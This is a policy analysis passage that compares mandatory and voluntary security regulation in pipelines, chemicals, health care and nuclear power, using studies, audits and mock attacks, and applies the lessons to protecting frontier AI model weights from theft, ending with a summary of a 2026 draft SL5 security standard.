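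These requirements addressed the weaknesses behind the Colonial shutdown. A second login factor would have made the stolen password much less useful. Colonial might have kept the fuel moving while it repaired its business computers if it had had a reliable barrier between its networks. The controls would probably have reduced the harm from this one attack, though DarkSide might have found another way in.

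TSA has published little about how well pipelines now resist attack. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that TSA needed to better track operators' compliance with the 2021 directives and follow up on it. TSA has kept renewing the directives, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules.

The United States appears to have had no similar pipeline shutdown since 2021. But nothing on that scale had happened before Colonial either, so a few years without one are weak evidence that the directives worked. Other events could also explain the lack of shutdowns. The government recovered about half the value of the ransom, DarkSide disbanded under pressure, insurers became less willing to cover companies without multifactor login, and pipeline executives saw Colonial's chief executive questioned by Congress.

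### Chemicals

The best research on a voluntary programme is about the chemical industry, though it covers pollution and accidents rather than security. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry faced intense public distrust. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that every member had to accept. For years no outsider checked whether members followed them, and the association didn't expel members for poor performance.

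In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government records of toxic releases to compare members' plants with other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

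Comparing Responsible Care members with non-members could be unfair to the programme if the companies that joined would have done badly anyway. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with statistically similar plants outside the programme. Plants in their sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions.

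In a companion study, the same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a large reduction. A plausible explanation is that pollution mostly harms the neighbours, while an explosion also destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers. This fits the Gordon-Loeb model, in which a company spends enough to protect itself but too little to protect others. Given the accident result, Responsible Care can't support a general claim that voluntary programmes fail.

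Security, unlike pollution or accident prevention, involves an intelligent opponent. The association added a security code to Responsible Care in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and required members to assess their plants' vulnerabilities and fix them. GAO estimated in 2003 that members owned only about 7% of the roughly 15,000 American facilities with large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Members' plants tended to be large, but even if every member had complied, the code would not have covered most sites.

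Congress authorised a mandatory programme in 2006, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) followed in 2007. Companies had to report their holdings of about 300 listed chemicals to the Department of Homeland Security. The department decided which sites were high-risk, and each of those needed a security plan that met 18 standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and protecting computers. Mitch and colleagues explain that the standards specified results rather than methods because a fence may suit a factory, but a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one laboratory is better off controlling who enters that building.

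CFATS was binding, but it accomplished little in its first five years because the department couldn't process the plans. Without approved plans, the law lacked the approvals and inspections that were supposed to make it effective. By the end of 2011 the department had received thousands of plans and approved none. In 2013 GAO estimated that reviewing the backlog could take another seven to nine years, but the department later sped up the work and finished well ahead of that estimate.

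The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) also depended on companies to report themselves. In April 2013 a fertiliser warehouse exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people. It had held about 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, about 1,350 times the amount that required a report, but its owner had never sent one to the Department of Homeland Security. The site was exactly the kind that CFATS was meant to find, although the explosion wasn't a known terrorist attack.

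By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran it, scored sites' security before and after the process and reported an average improvement of more than half. However, CISA had a reason to score its own programme generously, and the scores were based on sites' protective measures, not their resistance to attackers. The cybersecurity guidance dated from 2009, so a site could satisfy it and still be poorly prepared for a modern attack.

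CISA also reported that more than 3,000 sites had removed their listed chemicals or reduced them enough to leave the high-risk group. This is better evidence of reduced risk, since nobody can steal a chemical from a site that no longer has it. Part of the risk may have moved elsewhere, for example to a supplier that makes smaller and more frequent deliveries. Some companies may also have had business reasons to change their chemicals.

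Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023 after a senator blocked a quick renewal, and appears not to have restored it since. CISA can no longer require security plans, inspect sites or check workers' names against the government's terrorist watchlist. Chemical security is voluntary again, and CISA offers advice and optional assessments through another programme, ChemLock.

It is hard to tell from the lapse what the mandate added, because the government lost its best source of data when it lost the power to inspect. Before the lapse, CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third found at least one security gap. At that rate, inspectors would have made about 6,400 visits between the lapse and early December 2026 and found gaps on more than 2,000 of them. Nobody knows how many such gaps now exist or how many companies have fixed them voluntarily.

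There have been no publicly reported terrorist attacks on former CFATS sites since the lapse. That is weak evidence that the mandate was unnecessary, because such attacks were extremely rare both before and during the mandate. Sites also still have the fences, cameras and locks they already bought. Any decline in security will probably be gradual, as equipment wears out, trained staff leave and new sites open without writing security plans.

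### What each case measured

None of the four cases provides good evidence on all the measures of security uplift. The table compares what is publicly known about each.

| Industry | Policy and coverage | Installed controls | Penetration tests | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Critical control centres projected to rise from 425 to 553 | Recent audits found most requirements met, with some gaps | No published results | Unknown; no known major blackout from a cyberattack before or after |
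| Defence contractors | 110 binding requirements, mostly self-attested | 2019 audit found basic controls missing; no published comparison since | No published results | Unknown |
| Pipelines | Binding directives for about 100 critical operators | Operators must install and test controls; few published results | No published results | Unknown; no known repeat of Colonial |
| Chemicals (CFATS) | About 3,200 high-risk sites by 2023 | Higher security scores from the agency; over 3,000 sites removed or reduced chemicals | No published results | Unknown |

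The evidence is strongest on whether companies installed security controls, but even there it is partly a matter of judgement whether legal requirements were the cause. In May 2025, GAO gathered the views of 12 industry representatives from several sectors. A few said that executives had been hard to persuade to invest in cybersecurity before federal rules required it, while others complained that compliance took money and staff away from security. People who deal with regulators for a living may exaggerate either point, but the first fits the record of pipelines, where TSA had for years offered advice that operators were free to ignore.

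Woods and Böhme's review suggests that more controls lead to fewer successful attacks, at least by ordinary criminals. A mandate that makes companies install useful controls therefore probably prevents some break-ins, although none of these four industries has counted them. The effect could be small or large, depending on which controls the companies would have installed anyway.

This reasoning is much less reliable for state-level attackers, who can wait for years and avoid doing anything a victim would notice. In November 2023 a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned that a Chinese state group was in its network. The group had been there for more than 300 days without interrupting anyone's power.

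## Whether mandates produce protection or paperwork

The records from electricity, defence, pipelines and chemicals mostly show which controls companies installed. Researchers have also tried to measure outcomes by counting breaches at organisations under different rules or by staging attacks on them. Laws that only require companies to disclose breaches have had little detectable effect on the number of breaches. Some rules that require security measures seem to have helped, mainly at organisations whose security had been poor. Organisations that regulators rarely checked reported high compliance while lacking basic safeguards.

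### Voluntary and compelled investment in health care

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) provides the most direct evidence for voluntary investment. It followed 2,386 American health care organisations from 2005 to 2009 and separated proactive investment, made before a breach, from reactive investment, made after one. Proactive investment was associated with fewer later breaches, but legal pressure weakened the association. Kwon and Johnson concluded that proactive investment is more effective when it is voluntary. *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) found that investing early was also cheaper overall, after counting the cost of disclosing breaches.

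The study used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here it measures how long an organisation goes without a breach. The model estimates the hazard, which is the chance of a breach in the next short period for an organisation that has not yet had one. Each factor multiplies the hazard by a ratio, so a ratio of 0.96 means a hazard 4% lower.

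One version of the model values each organisation's controls in money, using typical prices for six technologies such as firewalls and encryption. Its main estimates amount to this formula:

hazard = baseline × exp(−0.041 × investment − 1.550 × law + 0.032 × investment × law)

Here "investment" is proactive investment, measured in the study's own units, and "law" is 1 for an organisation under legal pressure and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula, setting the hazard at 1 for an organisation with no investment and no legal pressure.

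| Proactive investment | Hazard without legal pressure | Hazard with legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 10 units | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 20 units | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Each unit of investment lowers the hazard by about 4% without legal pressure and by less than 1% with it, which favours voluntary standards. But the hazard is much lower with legal pressure at every level of investment in the table. On these estimates, two organisations with equal investment, one under legal pressure and one not, would face the same hazard only if each invested about 48 units.

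Neither result is strong evidence of causation, because states that passed laws may have differed from the others in ways the model didn't account for. The estimate that legal pressure weakens investment is also only about 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is borderline statistical significance.

Even if the weakening is real, pressure may not have made anyone less safe. Suppose ten keen hospitals install a control voluntarily and use it well, which lowers their yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 5%. A law then makes ten reluctant hospitals install it too, and their chance falls from 10% to only 8%. A researcher would correctly find that the average benefit per hospital dropped from 5 percentage points to 3.5, but the law would also have cut the expected number of breaches across all twenty from 1.5 a year to 1.3.

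The study could also count only known breaches, so if hospitals under legal pressure detected more of their breaches, their investment would look less effective than it was.

### Which organisations gain from having to comply

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in mature ones. The paper suggests that mature hospitals already care about security for its own sake, while immature ones act because they have to comply.

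*Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012) analysed a survey in which 204 hospitals rated their own compliance with HIPAA, the main federal law on patient data. The average rating was 6.59 out of 7, but these ratings are a poor guide to what the hospitals did. The 30 hospitals with the fewest security practices had large gaps. Of these, 97% had signed agreements with outside contractors about protecting data, but only 20% had third-party training programmes and 13% regularly audited the processes through which they shared patient data with outsiders. A signed agreement costs little and is easy to show to an inspector, but it doesn't stop a contractor's untrained employee from giving away a password.

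Corey Angst, who studied breaches at hospitals, warns in Security Magazine that buying security systems also isn't enough without new training and procedures, and that the benefits take time to appear.

Controls can still make a large difference, whatever the reason for adopting them. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms that knew about the government's 2017 security guidance. Firms with more precautions at first appeared to have more incidents, partly because firms often buy protection after an attack.

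To correct for this, the researchers compared firms that had fully implemented the guidance with those that hadn't, since the first group had probably strengthened its defences before the year the survey covered. After this correction, firms with more precautions had fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor login and prompt updates, reduced the estimated yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

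This method assumes that firms following the guidance had fewer incidents only because they had more precautions. A firm that takes a 140-page security document seriously may also supervise its staff better, and the method would count that benefit as an effect of the precautions. Firms that followed the guidance had only about one more precaution on average than those that didn't (15.8 out of 20 against 14.7), so a modest error could greatly exaggerate the estimate. "Incidents" included attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with as well as successful ones.

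The Israeli guidance was voluntary for these firms. Of the 2,020 that answered the survey, fewer than half knew about the guidance and 384 (19%) reported implementing it fully. The results are encouraging about the precautions themselves, but less so about how many firms will follow official advice when they aren't required to.

### Laws that only require disclosure

Every US state passed a breach-notification law between 2003 and 2018. These laws make companies tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Supporters expected companies to spend more on security for fear of losing customers after announcing a breach.

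*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) uses data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for 2005 to 2019. It compares the change in breaches in states that had just passed a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. It finds no significant fall in the number of breaches or exposed records. Laws that let residents sue companies did no better. Identity theft fell in the early years, but the improvement didn't last.

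The paper describes these results as precise estimates of no effect, but the margins of error are wide. The central estimate is that a law reduced the number of breaches by about 4%, with a 95% range from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For exposed records, the range runs from a 71% fall to a more than fourfold increase. Notification laws could therefore have prevented a fair number of breaches without this method detecting the effect.

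The laws' reach also makes their effect hard to detect. A state's law protects its residents wherever the company is based, so California's 2003 law put pressure on national companies even in states that had no law yet. This would shrink the measured difference between states with and without laws. Better reporting could also have hidden a real fall in breaches, though Vaaler and Greenwood think it very unlikely that the two effects cancelled out exactly. Their identity-theft figures come from consumers' complaints, so they don't depend on companies reporting breaches honestly.

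One possible reason for a weak effect is that customers don't punish companies much. In 2014, hackers used a supplier's stolen login to take details of 56 million payment cards from the home-improvement chain Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined debit-card sales at 302 of the chain's stores for 20 weeks around the announcement of the breach. All the stores belonged to the breached company, so the researchers compared 188 stores that had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, where angry customers could easily switch, with 114 that didn't.

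The study found no sign that customers switched. Its estimate for store visits makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely, but its estimate for sales is much less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of around 16%. The data covered only debit-card payments through one bank, and one hardware retailer can't represent every industry. Still, if a company can expose 56 million cards without a noticeable loss of customers, the fear of losing customers is a weak reason to spend heavily on security.

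These results are evidence against relying on disclosure, but not against mandates that set security requirements. Greenwood himself suggested that federal law could require minimum protections, such as NIST's standards, according to George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024).

A disclosure law also does little if companies don't report. Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals, railways and water companies, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used freedom-of-information requests to collect the totals from each regulator and found 30 cyber incidents reported in 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre had recorded 89 significant incidents in the year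 to August 2024. Reports also came late. Of 20 incidents reported to the Scottish Government, 11 took more than 72 hours to report.

The gap between 30 and 89 overstates how many incidents organisations illegally failed to report. The two counts cover different twelve-month periods, and the centre also helps large organisations that the regulations don't cover. Regulators also set different thresholds. In English health care, the department received reports from 54 organisations in 2024, but only six met its threshold, and five of those were ransomware attacks.

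Ransomware dominates the reported incidents partly because the rules base reporting on disruption. A spy who copies files without interrupting a service may not cause a reportable incident. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would extend reporting to events that could cause harm. Ali and Hicks measured how well the regulations collect information, so their figures can't show whether British services became easier or harder to attack.

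### Rules that require security measures

Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, argues that breach notification laws work best alongside rules that require companies to plan their security. He analysed 2,107 breaches reported between 2000 and 2010. Of these, 810 were at health care and financial organisations, which were already subject to federal security rules when states introduced notification laws. The other 1,297 were at organisations that mostly were not subject to such rules.

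From about mid-2008, reported breaches fell in both groups, but nearly four times as fast in the group without federal rules. Thaw interprets this as evidence for the federal rules. He reasons that if both groups had the same incentives and resources, the regulated organisations must have improved more slowly because they were better protected to begin with. He concludes that federal rules combined with disclosure laws may be up to four times as effective as disclosure laws alone.

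The same figures would fit the opposite explanation, that the regulated organisations were worse at improving. The decline in their reported breaches wasn't statistically significant. The unregulated group also had more breaches to eliminate, and adjusting for the two groups' totals reduces the ratio from about 3.9 to 2.5. Thaw acknowledges that his results depend on assuming equal incentives and on the comparison's start date. His "four times" remains a hypothesis about protection because the data directly show only how fast reports fell.

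Thaw also interviewed the security chiefs of nine large organisations, whose accounts better explain how rules change behaviour. Five said that notification laws strongly influenced what they did. Most of these laws exempt encrypted data, and one health care organisation quickly encrypted 40,000 laptops to qualify for the exemption. Encryption does protect the data on a stolen laptop. But another security chief, who described the approach as "If it moves, encrypt it", complained that encryption had taken over the budget for defences against more sophisticated attacks.

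The exemption could also reward weak protection. Thaw points out that it would probably cover files encrypted with Microsoft Office 2003, even though attackers could easily break that encryption. Broader rules such as HIPAA, which require organisations to assess their own risks and respond reasonably, made managers rely more on their security specialists. But because regulators hadn't explained what was "reasonable", the specialists struggled to justify larger budgets. These effects support a mix of the two approaches better than the four-to-one ratio does. A few specific requirements give a security chief something to insist on, while a duty to assess risks covers threats those requirements omit.

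*What Work?*, a 2021 dissertation by Grindal, tested whether the trend in reported breaches changed after each of four American interventions. It found no effect from a Massachusetts data security law, a 2009 federal law that strengthened HIPAA, or the FTC's case against Wyndham Hotels. New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies were followed by about 27 fewer reported breaches in the next year.

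New York's rules are unusually specific. From 2017 they phased in requirements for measures such as multifactor login and regular penetration tests, and a senior officer or the board had to certify compliance each year. Grindal thinks that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why New York did better. The result could also be due to chance, since four tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. Even if the effect is real, it applies only to one state's financial industry for one year.

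Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may have had a larger effect. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) estimates that it reduced one measure of stolen data on illicit markets by 60%. GDPR requires appropriate security, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations of the law. It also discourages companies from keeping data they don't need, so thieves may have found less to steal as well as better defences, much as some chemical plants became safer by getting rid of dangerous chemicals.

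At industrial sites, rules may do more to limit the damage from attacks than to prevent them. Christopher's *Drive Regulations into Response* describes a 2025 survey by the training company SANS of organisations that run industrial equipment. Regulated and unregulated sites had incidents at about the same rate, but regulated sites reported roughly half the financial and safety impacts. Christopher attributes the smaller impacts to organisations rehearsing their incident plans and using their compliance documents in daily work, rather than to the rules themselves.

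That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. Organisations reported their own incidents and losses, and regulated sites may be larger, richer or better at detecting minor incidents. Christopher gives no sample size, and his article promotes SANS courses on compliance. Even if the result is accurate, limiting damage is more useful against an attack that stops a factory than against one that copies a secret.

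### How enforcement changed the results of HIPAA

Since 2005, HIPAA's Security Rule has required most American health care organisations to protect electronic patient records. They have to assess their risks, control access and train staff, but the rule leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so. It didn't require certification or inspection, so in practice organisations assessed their own compliance.

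The first enforcer, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, mostly waited for complaints. In 2008 the health department's inspector general reported that the agency hadn't reviewed any organisation's compliance on its own initiative. The inspector general's auditors then examined seven hospitals and in 2011 reported 151 weaknesses, 124 of which they rated high-impact. Seven hospitals are too few to represent thousands, but these still had serious problems after years under a binding rule.

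This also limits what Kwon and Johnson's survival model can show about mandates. Their data cover 2005 to 2009, when HIPAA already applied to hospitals but hardly anyone checked compliance. The hospitals that invested "voluntarily" in security were therefore under a weakly enforced federal mandate. The study doesn't compare voluntary security with an actively enforced mandate.

Congress ordered periodic audits in 2009, and the health department's Office for Civil Rights took over enforcement. In a 2011–2012 pilot, auditors visited 115 organisations. They found at least one security problem at 58 of the 59 health care providers whose security they assessed. About two thirds of the organisations had no complete and accurate risk assessment, which is the basis for the rest of the rule. Around the same time, hospitals rated their own compliance at 6.59 out of 7. Like the electric utilities that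 declared few critical assets, they judged themselves far more favourably than outsiders did.

The office audited another 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017, mostly by asking them for documents. It checked risk assessments, the first step the rule requires, at some of the health care providers, insurers and similar organisations. Only 14% of those it checked had substantially met the requirement, more than a decade after the rule took effect. The two rounds of audits used different samples and methods, so they can't show a trend.

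In November 2024 the inspector general criticised the audits for checking only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and both concerned administration. The auditors checked no physical or technical safeguards, so an organisation could have passed without anyone looking at its access controls. The Office for Civil Rights had also started no new audits since 2017 and had no firm process for making sure that organisations fixed the problems its auditors found. It replied that it had too little money, and that its investigative staff had shrunk while its workload grew. It has since announced audits of 50 organisations, focused on the requirements most relevant to hacking and ransomware.

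Penalties also depend on how a rule is worded. MD Anderson, a Texas cancer hospital, lost patient data on an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted memory sticks in 2012 and 2013. The US health department fined it $4.3 million. In 2021 a federal appeals court cancelled the fine, partly because the rule required only "a mechanism" for encrypting data. The hospital had a mechanism, and under the court's reading that satisfied the requirement even though staff hadn't used it on those devices.

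A prescriptive rule can avoid this problem, but only if it lists the right control. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, through a remote-access system that lacked multifactor authentication. The attack exposed data on about 190 million people and disrupted payments across the United States. HIPAA didn't explicitly require multifactor authentication at the time. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed adding it in January 2025, long after other standards had made it a basic precaution.

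### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has tested plants' resistance much more directly. In its mock attacks, a small team tries to break into a plant and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. The plant's guards try to stop them. Observers then judge whether a real attack would have succeeded, so the NRC can find a weak plant before anyone attacks it.

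The NRC ran 81 of these tests between 1991 and 2001. The attackers succeeded in 37, or 46%, according to congressional testimony in 2002 by David Orrik, who had led the programme. No terrorist group attacked an American nuclear plant in those years, so a count of real attacks would not have revealed these weaknesses. All of the plants already had to follow detailed security rules, but the tests showed that many could comply on paper and still fail to stop a small team of attackers.

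The tests were expensive and embarrassing. In 1998 the NRC cancelled them to save money, then restored them after press reports and political criticism. The industry proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed, and in 2001 the NRC agreed to try this. A plant's managers know its weak points, so they can design useful exercises, but they also have a reason to choose scenarios their guards can win. The attacks of 11 September 2001 came before the trial had properly begun, and the NRC suspended its exercises.

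The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a tougher programme of mock attacks on nuclear plants in late 2004. It tested each plant about every three years instead of every eight, using better-trained attackers and laser equipment to record hits. Congress made the three-year schedule compulsory in 2005. Since then, according to the NRC's annual reports, the attackers have typically succeeded at no more than a few of the roughly twenty plants tested each year.

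The drop in failure rates looks like a large improvement, and at least part of it is probably real. After 2001 the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their barriers, patrols and guard forces. By the industry's count, the number of guards rose from roughly 5,000 to 8,000. But the rules of the tests changed at the same time, so the old and new failure rates aren't directly comparable. The results also don't show how much of any improvement came from testing and how much from the new security orders, since plants had to prepare for both.

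Critics have long questioned how realistic the attacks are. GAO reported in 2003 that plants had received up to a year's notice of the earlier tests, and that some had added guards or barriers in preparation. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some used rubber guns. These faults should have made the tests easier to pass, which makes the 46% failure rate more worrying.

The later programme fixed some of these problems but created a conflict of interest. The industry chose the security company Wackenhut, which guarded almost half of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. The NRC responded that it designed the attacks itself and kept the attackers separate from the guards they faced. A regulator needs some separation between testers and the sites they test if weak sites are to fail its tests, as the lenient scanners in the payment card industry also showed.

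The NRC also decides how strong the attackers are by defining a "design basis threat", the size and weapons of the force that a plant must be able to defeat. It keeps the details secret. GAO found in 2006 that the NRC had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, and warned that this gave the appearance of basing the threat on what plants could afford to stop rather than on what terrorists might do. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a plant could stop a larger or better-armed group.

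Nuclear plants still receive advance notice of security exercises, partly so that nobody mistakes one for a real attack and opens fire. The results therefore show how guards perform when they expect a test. In 2007, a guard at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where operators had once slept in the control room, secretly filmed his colleagues asleep on duty. An exercise announced weeks ahead would probably have missed this.

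## How far the comparison carries over to model weights

Other industries are a fair guide to what AI developers will do when they could install a security control but would rather spend the money elsewhere. The comparison is poor for attacks by the most capable states, because few of those industries had to stop such attacks and no AI developer can yet stop them reliably, whatever the law requires.

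### How frontier developers differ from other industries

| Feature of frontier developers | Contrast with the industries studied | Which way it cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Thousands of chemical plants and hospitals, over 100,000 defence contractors | For mandates, because a small staff could inspect them all |
| State-level attackers | Mostly criminals, accidents and breakdowns | Against relying on past results, voluntary or mandatory |
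| One irreversible loss | Many smaller losses, often repairable | For checks before a theft, against relying on penalties afterwards |
| Almost no incident data | Regular breaches, frauds or shutdowns to count | Against confident claims for any standard |
| Controls that slow researchers | Controls mainly on routine operations | For mandates if rivals would race, against them if the controls are wrong |
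| Fast-changing systems | Equipment that may last for decades | Against detailed legal requirements |
| Regulators short of expertise | The same shortage, spread over more companies | Against mandates that lack a skilled inspectorate |

The small number of companies would help a regulator most. Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing HIPAA at one point had only 60 investigators for the whole health sector. The same number of staff would provide five full-time inspectors for each of the twelve developers that have adopted safety frameworks. With only twelve security plans to review, a regulator would be unlikely to develop a backlog like the one that delayed thousands of chemical plants' plans.

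Inspectors would have to visit more sites than the developers' own, because cloud providers and customers also hold copies of models. NIST published a draft on securing AI data centres in the summer of 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft divides responsibility among a data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner. The industry's small size makes voluntary agreement easier, since a dozen security chiefs can settle on a control in one meeting. It also leaves a regulator dependent on a few companies for information, and perhaps for its officials' next jobs.

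The best evidence that security controls work comes from ordinary firms facing ordinary attackers. Two-factor login seems to have helped Israeli companies, but an intelligence service can bribe the employee who holds both factors. Defence contractors and nuclear plants offer a closer comparison. Chinese hackers stole data from a Navy contractor when contractors had a binding security rule but hardly anyone checked that they followed it. The nuclear regulator specified an attacking force and staged mock attacks with it, and AI inspectors could do the same with RAND's attacker classes. They could imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but they couldn't stage a billion-dollar operation that runs for years.

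Banks can cancel stolen card numbers, and engineers can restore power after a blackout, but nobody can cancel a stolen model. Inspections before a theft are therefore more useful than fines after it, whether a law or a contract provides for them. Governments also need to act before a disaster, whereas the US government set rules for electricity and pipelines only after disasters. If Congress acted only after a major theft of weights, the new rules would protect only later models.

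The nuclear operators' insurance arrangement would be hard to copy because an insurer can't calculate a premium from the one or two leaks that RAND (2024) counted. Mitch and colleagues add that there is little precedent for a developer's security failure doing serious harm to society. The lack of data weakens both the case for expensive rules and any claim that voluntary measures are working.

Security slows AI research more than it slows pipeline operations, because AI researchers constantly try new code on their models while pipeline equipment rarely changes. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some thought the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software interfaces, which let researchers use a model but make it hard to copy, would reduce but not eliminate the conflict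 between security and research.

This slowdown strengthens the case for imposing an effective control on every developer, so that none falls behind by adopting it alone. It also makes a regulator's mistakes more harmful, because the wrong control would slow the whole domestic industry without improving security.

AI systems also change faster than most regulations. In the seven years that American utilities waited for better rules on which facilities to protect, a developer could replace all its chips and change how it trains models. Regulators will struggle to keep up, because they need people who understand both AI and espionage. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists a shortage of security workers among the developers' problems, so an agency would compete for staff with companies that can pay much more, although it would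 need only dozens of experts.

### Four developers and two policies

Whether a mandate works better than voluntary standards depends partly on how thieves choose their targets. In an invented example, four developers each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. Under voluntary standards, two take security seriously and cut their risk to 2% each, while the other two do nothing. Under a mandate, all four meet a moderate requirement that cuts their risk to 6% each. The results are as follows:

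| Yearly chance of theft | No new standard | Voluntary standards | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theft, if the four risks are independent | 34.4% | 22.2% | 21.9% |
| The thief attacks the weakest developer | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Only one model is worth stealing, and a volunteer holds it | 10% | 2% | 6% |

The first row is 1 minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding theft. That is 1 − 0.9⁴ without a new standard, 1 − (0.98² × 0.9²) under voluntary standards and 1 − 0.94⁴ under the mandate. The last two are nearly equal because both policies reduce the average number of thefts from 0.4 to 0.24 a year. The mandate would lose its slight advantage if it cut each developer's risk only to 7%, which would leave a 25.2% chance of at least one theft.

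A criminal who wants any good model will look for the easiest target, as in the second row. Voluntary standards don't help in that case, because the two careless developers are as exposed as before. A state that wants the best model in the world will attack whichever developer has it, however good its defences, as in the third row.

The third row favours voluntary standards only because a volunteer holds the valuable model. If the chance of this is q, the risk under voluntary standards is 2q + 10(1 − q) per cent, which equals the mandate's 6% when q is one half. Voluntary standards therefore do better if the leading developer is more likely than not to be a volunteer. There is some support for this, since Anthropic has the clearest record on weight security and, according to Karpf, was ahead in late 2026. But the lead can change quickly, and Anthropic has withdrawn its commitment to state-level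 protection.

The example also assumes that the two careful developers relax to 6% when the law allows it. If they stayed at 2% while the law brought the others to 6%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 15.1%. The mandate would then do at least as well as voluntary standards in every row.

Theft would remain likely under either policy. If the yearly risks stayed the same for five years, the chance of at least one theft would be just over 70%, compared with 88% without a new standard. To keep the five-year chance below 10%, each of the four developers would have to reduce its yearly risk to about 0.5%. That may be achievable against criminals, but achieving it against the most capable states would require defences that don't yet exist.

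### Unwilling or unable

A developer that hasn't restricted access to its weights may be unwilling to accept the inconvenience, and a fine, a contract or public embarrassment could change its mind. But if no chip on the market has the protection that a standard requires, the developer can't comply, and a fine can only punish it or make it stop training.

Much of the work up to SL3 probably depends on willingness, money and a little time. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4. She leads a group working on SL5, so she is well informed, but this was her personal estimate and no developer had confirmed it.

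Developers lack SL5 security mostly because they can't achieve it. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require government help, partly because the attackers may know of many software flaws that nobody else does and have techniques years ahead of public knowledge. RAND thought off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

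Disconnecting the system from the internet would help, but a commercial model has to answer customers online. RAND's SL5 controls therefore keep the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", so protecting the copies that serve customers remains an unsolved problem. RAND recommended developing a sealed device that could run a model without revealing its weights, much as existing security hardware does with secret keys. RAND left out ideas that needed entirely new research, but many of the components on its list still had to be developed.

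SL5 also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. A private company can build a guarded room but can't investigate its employees as an intelligence agency would.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

The most detailed attempt to solve these problems comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March. The draft concentrates on measures that developers have to plan years ahead and leaves most of the other necessary controls for later versions.

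| Area | Main requirements | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; weights in separate "enclaves", each in a single facility, with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Long-distance links between sites may not withstand a state's attacks |
| Buildings | Rooms built like those for secret intelligence, with radio shielding, double-door entrances and no wireless devices | Construction takes a long time |
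| Chips | AI chips that hide the weights from the computer they are attached to and resist tampering | Chips on sale in early 2026 lacked some of these features |
| Staff | Five tiers of vetting and monitoring; two authorised people present in secure areas at all times | Private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as governments |
| Incoming data | Quarantine and screening of everything from outside | Nobody has a reliable way to detect data designed to corrupt a model |

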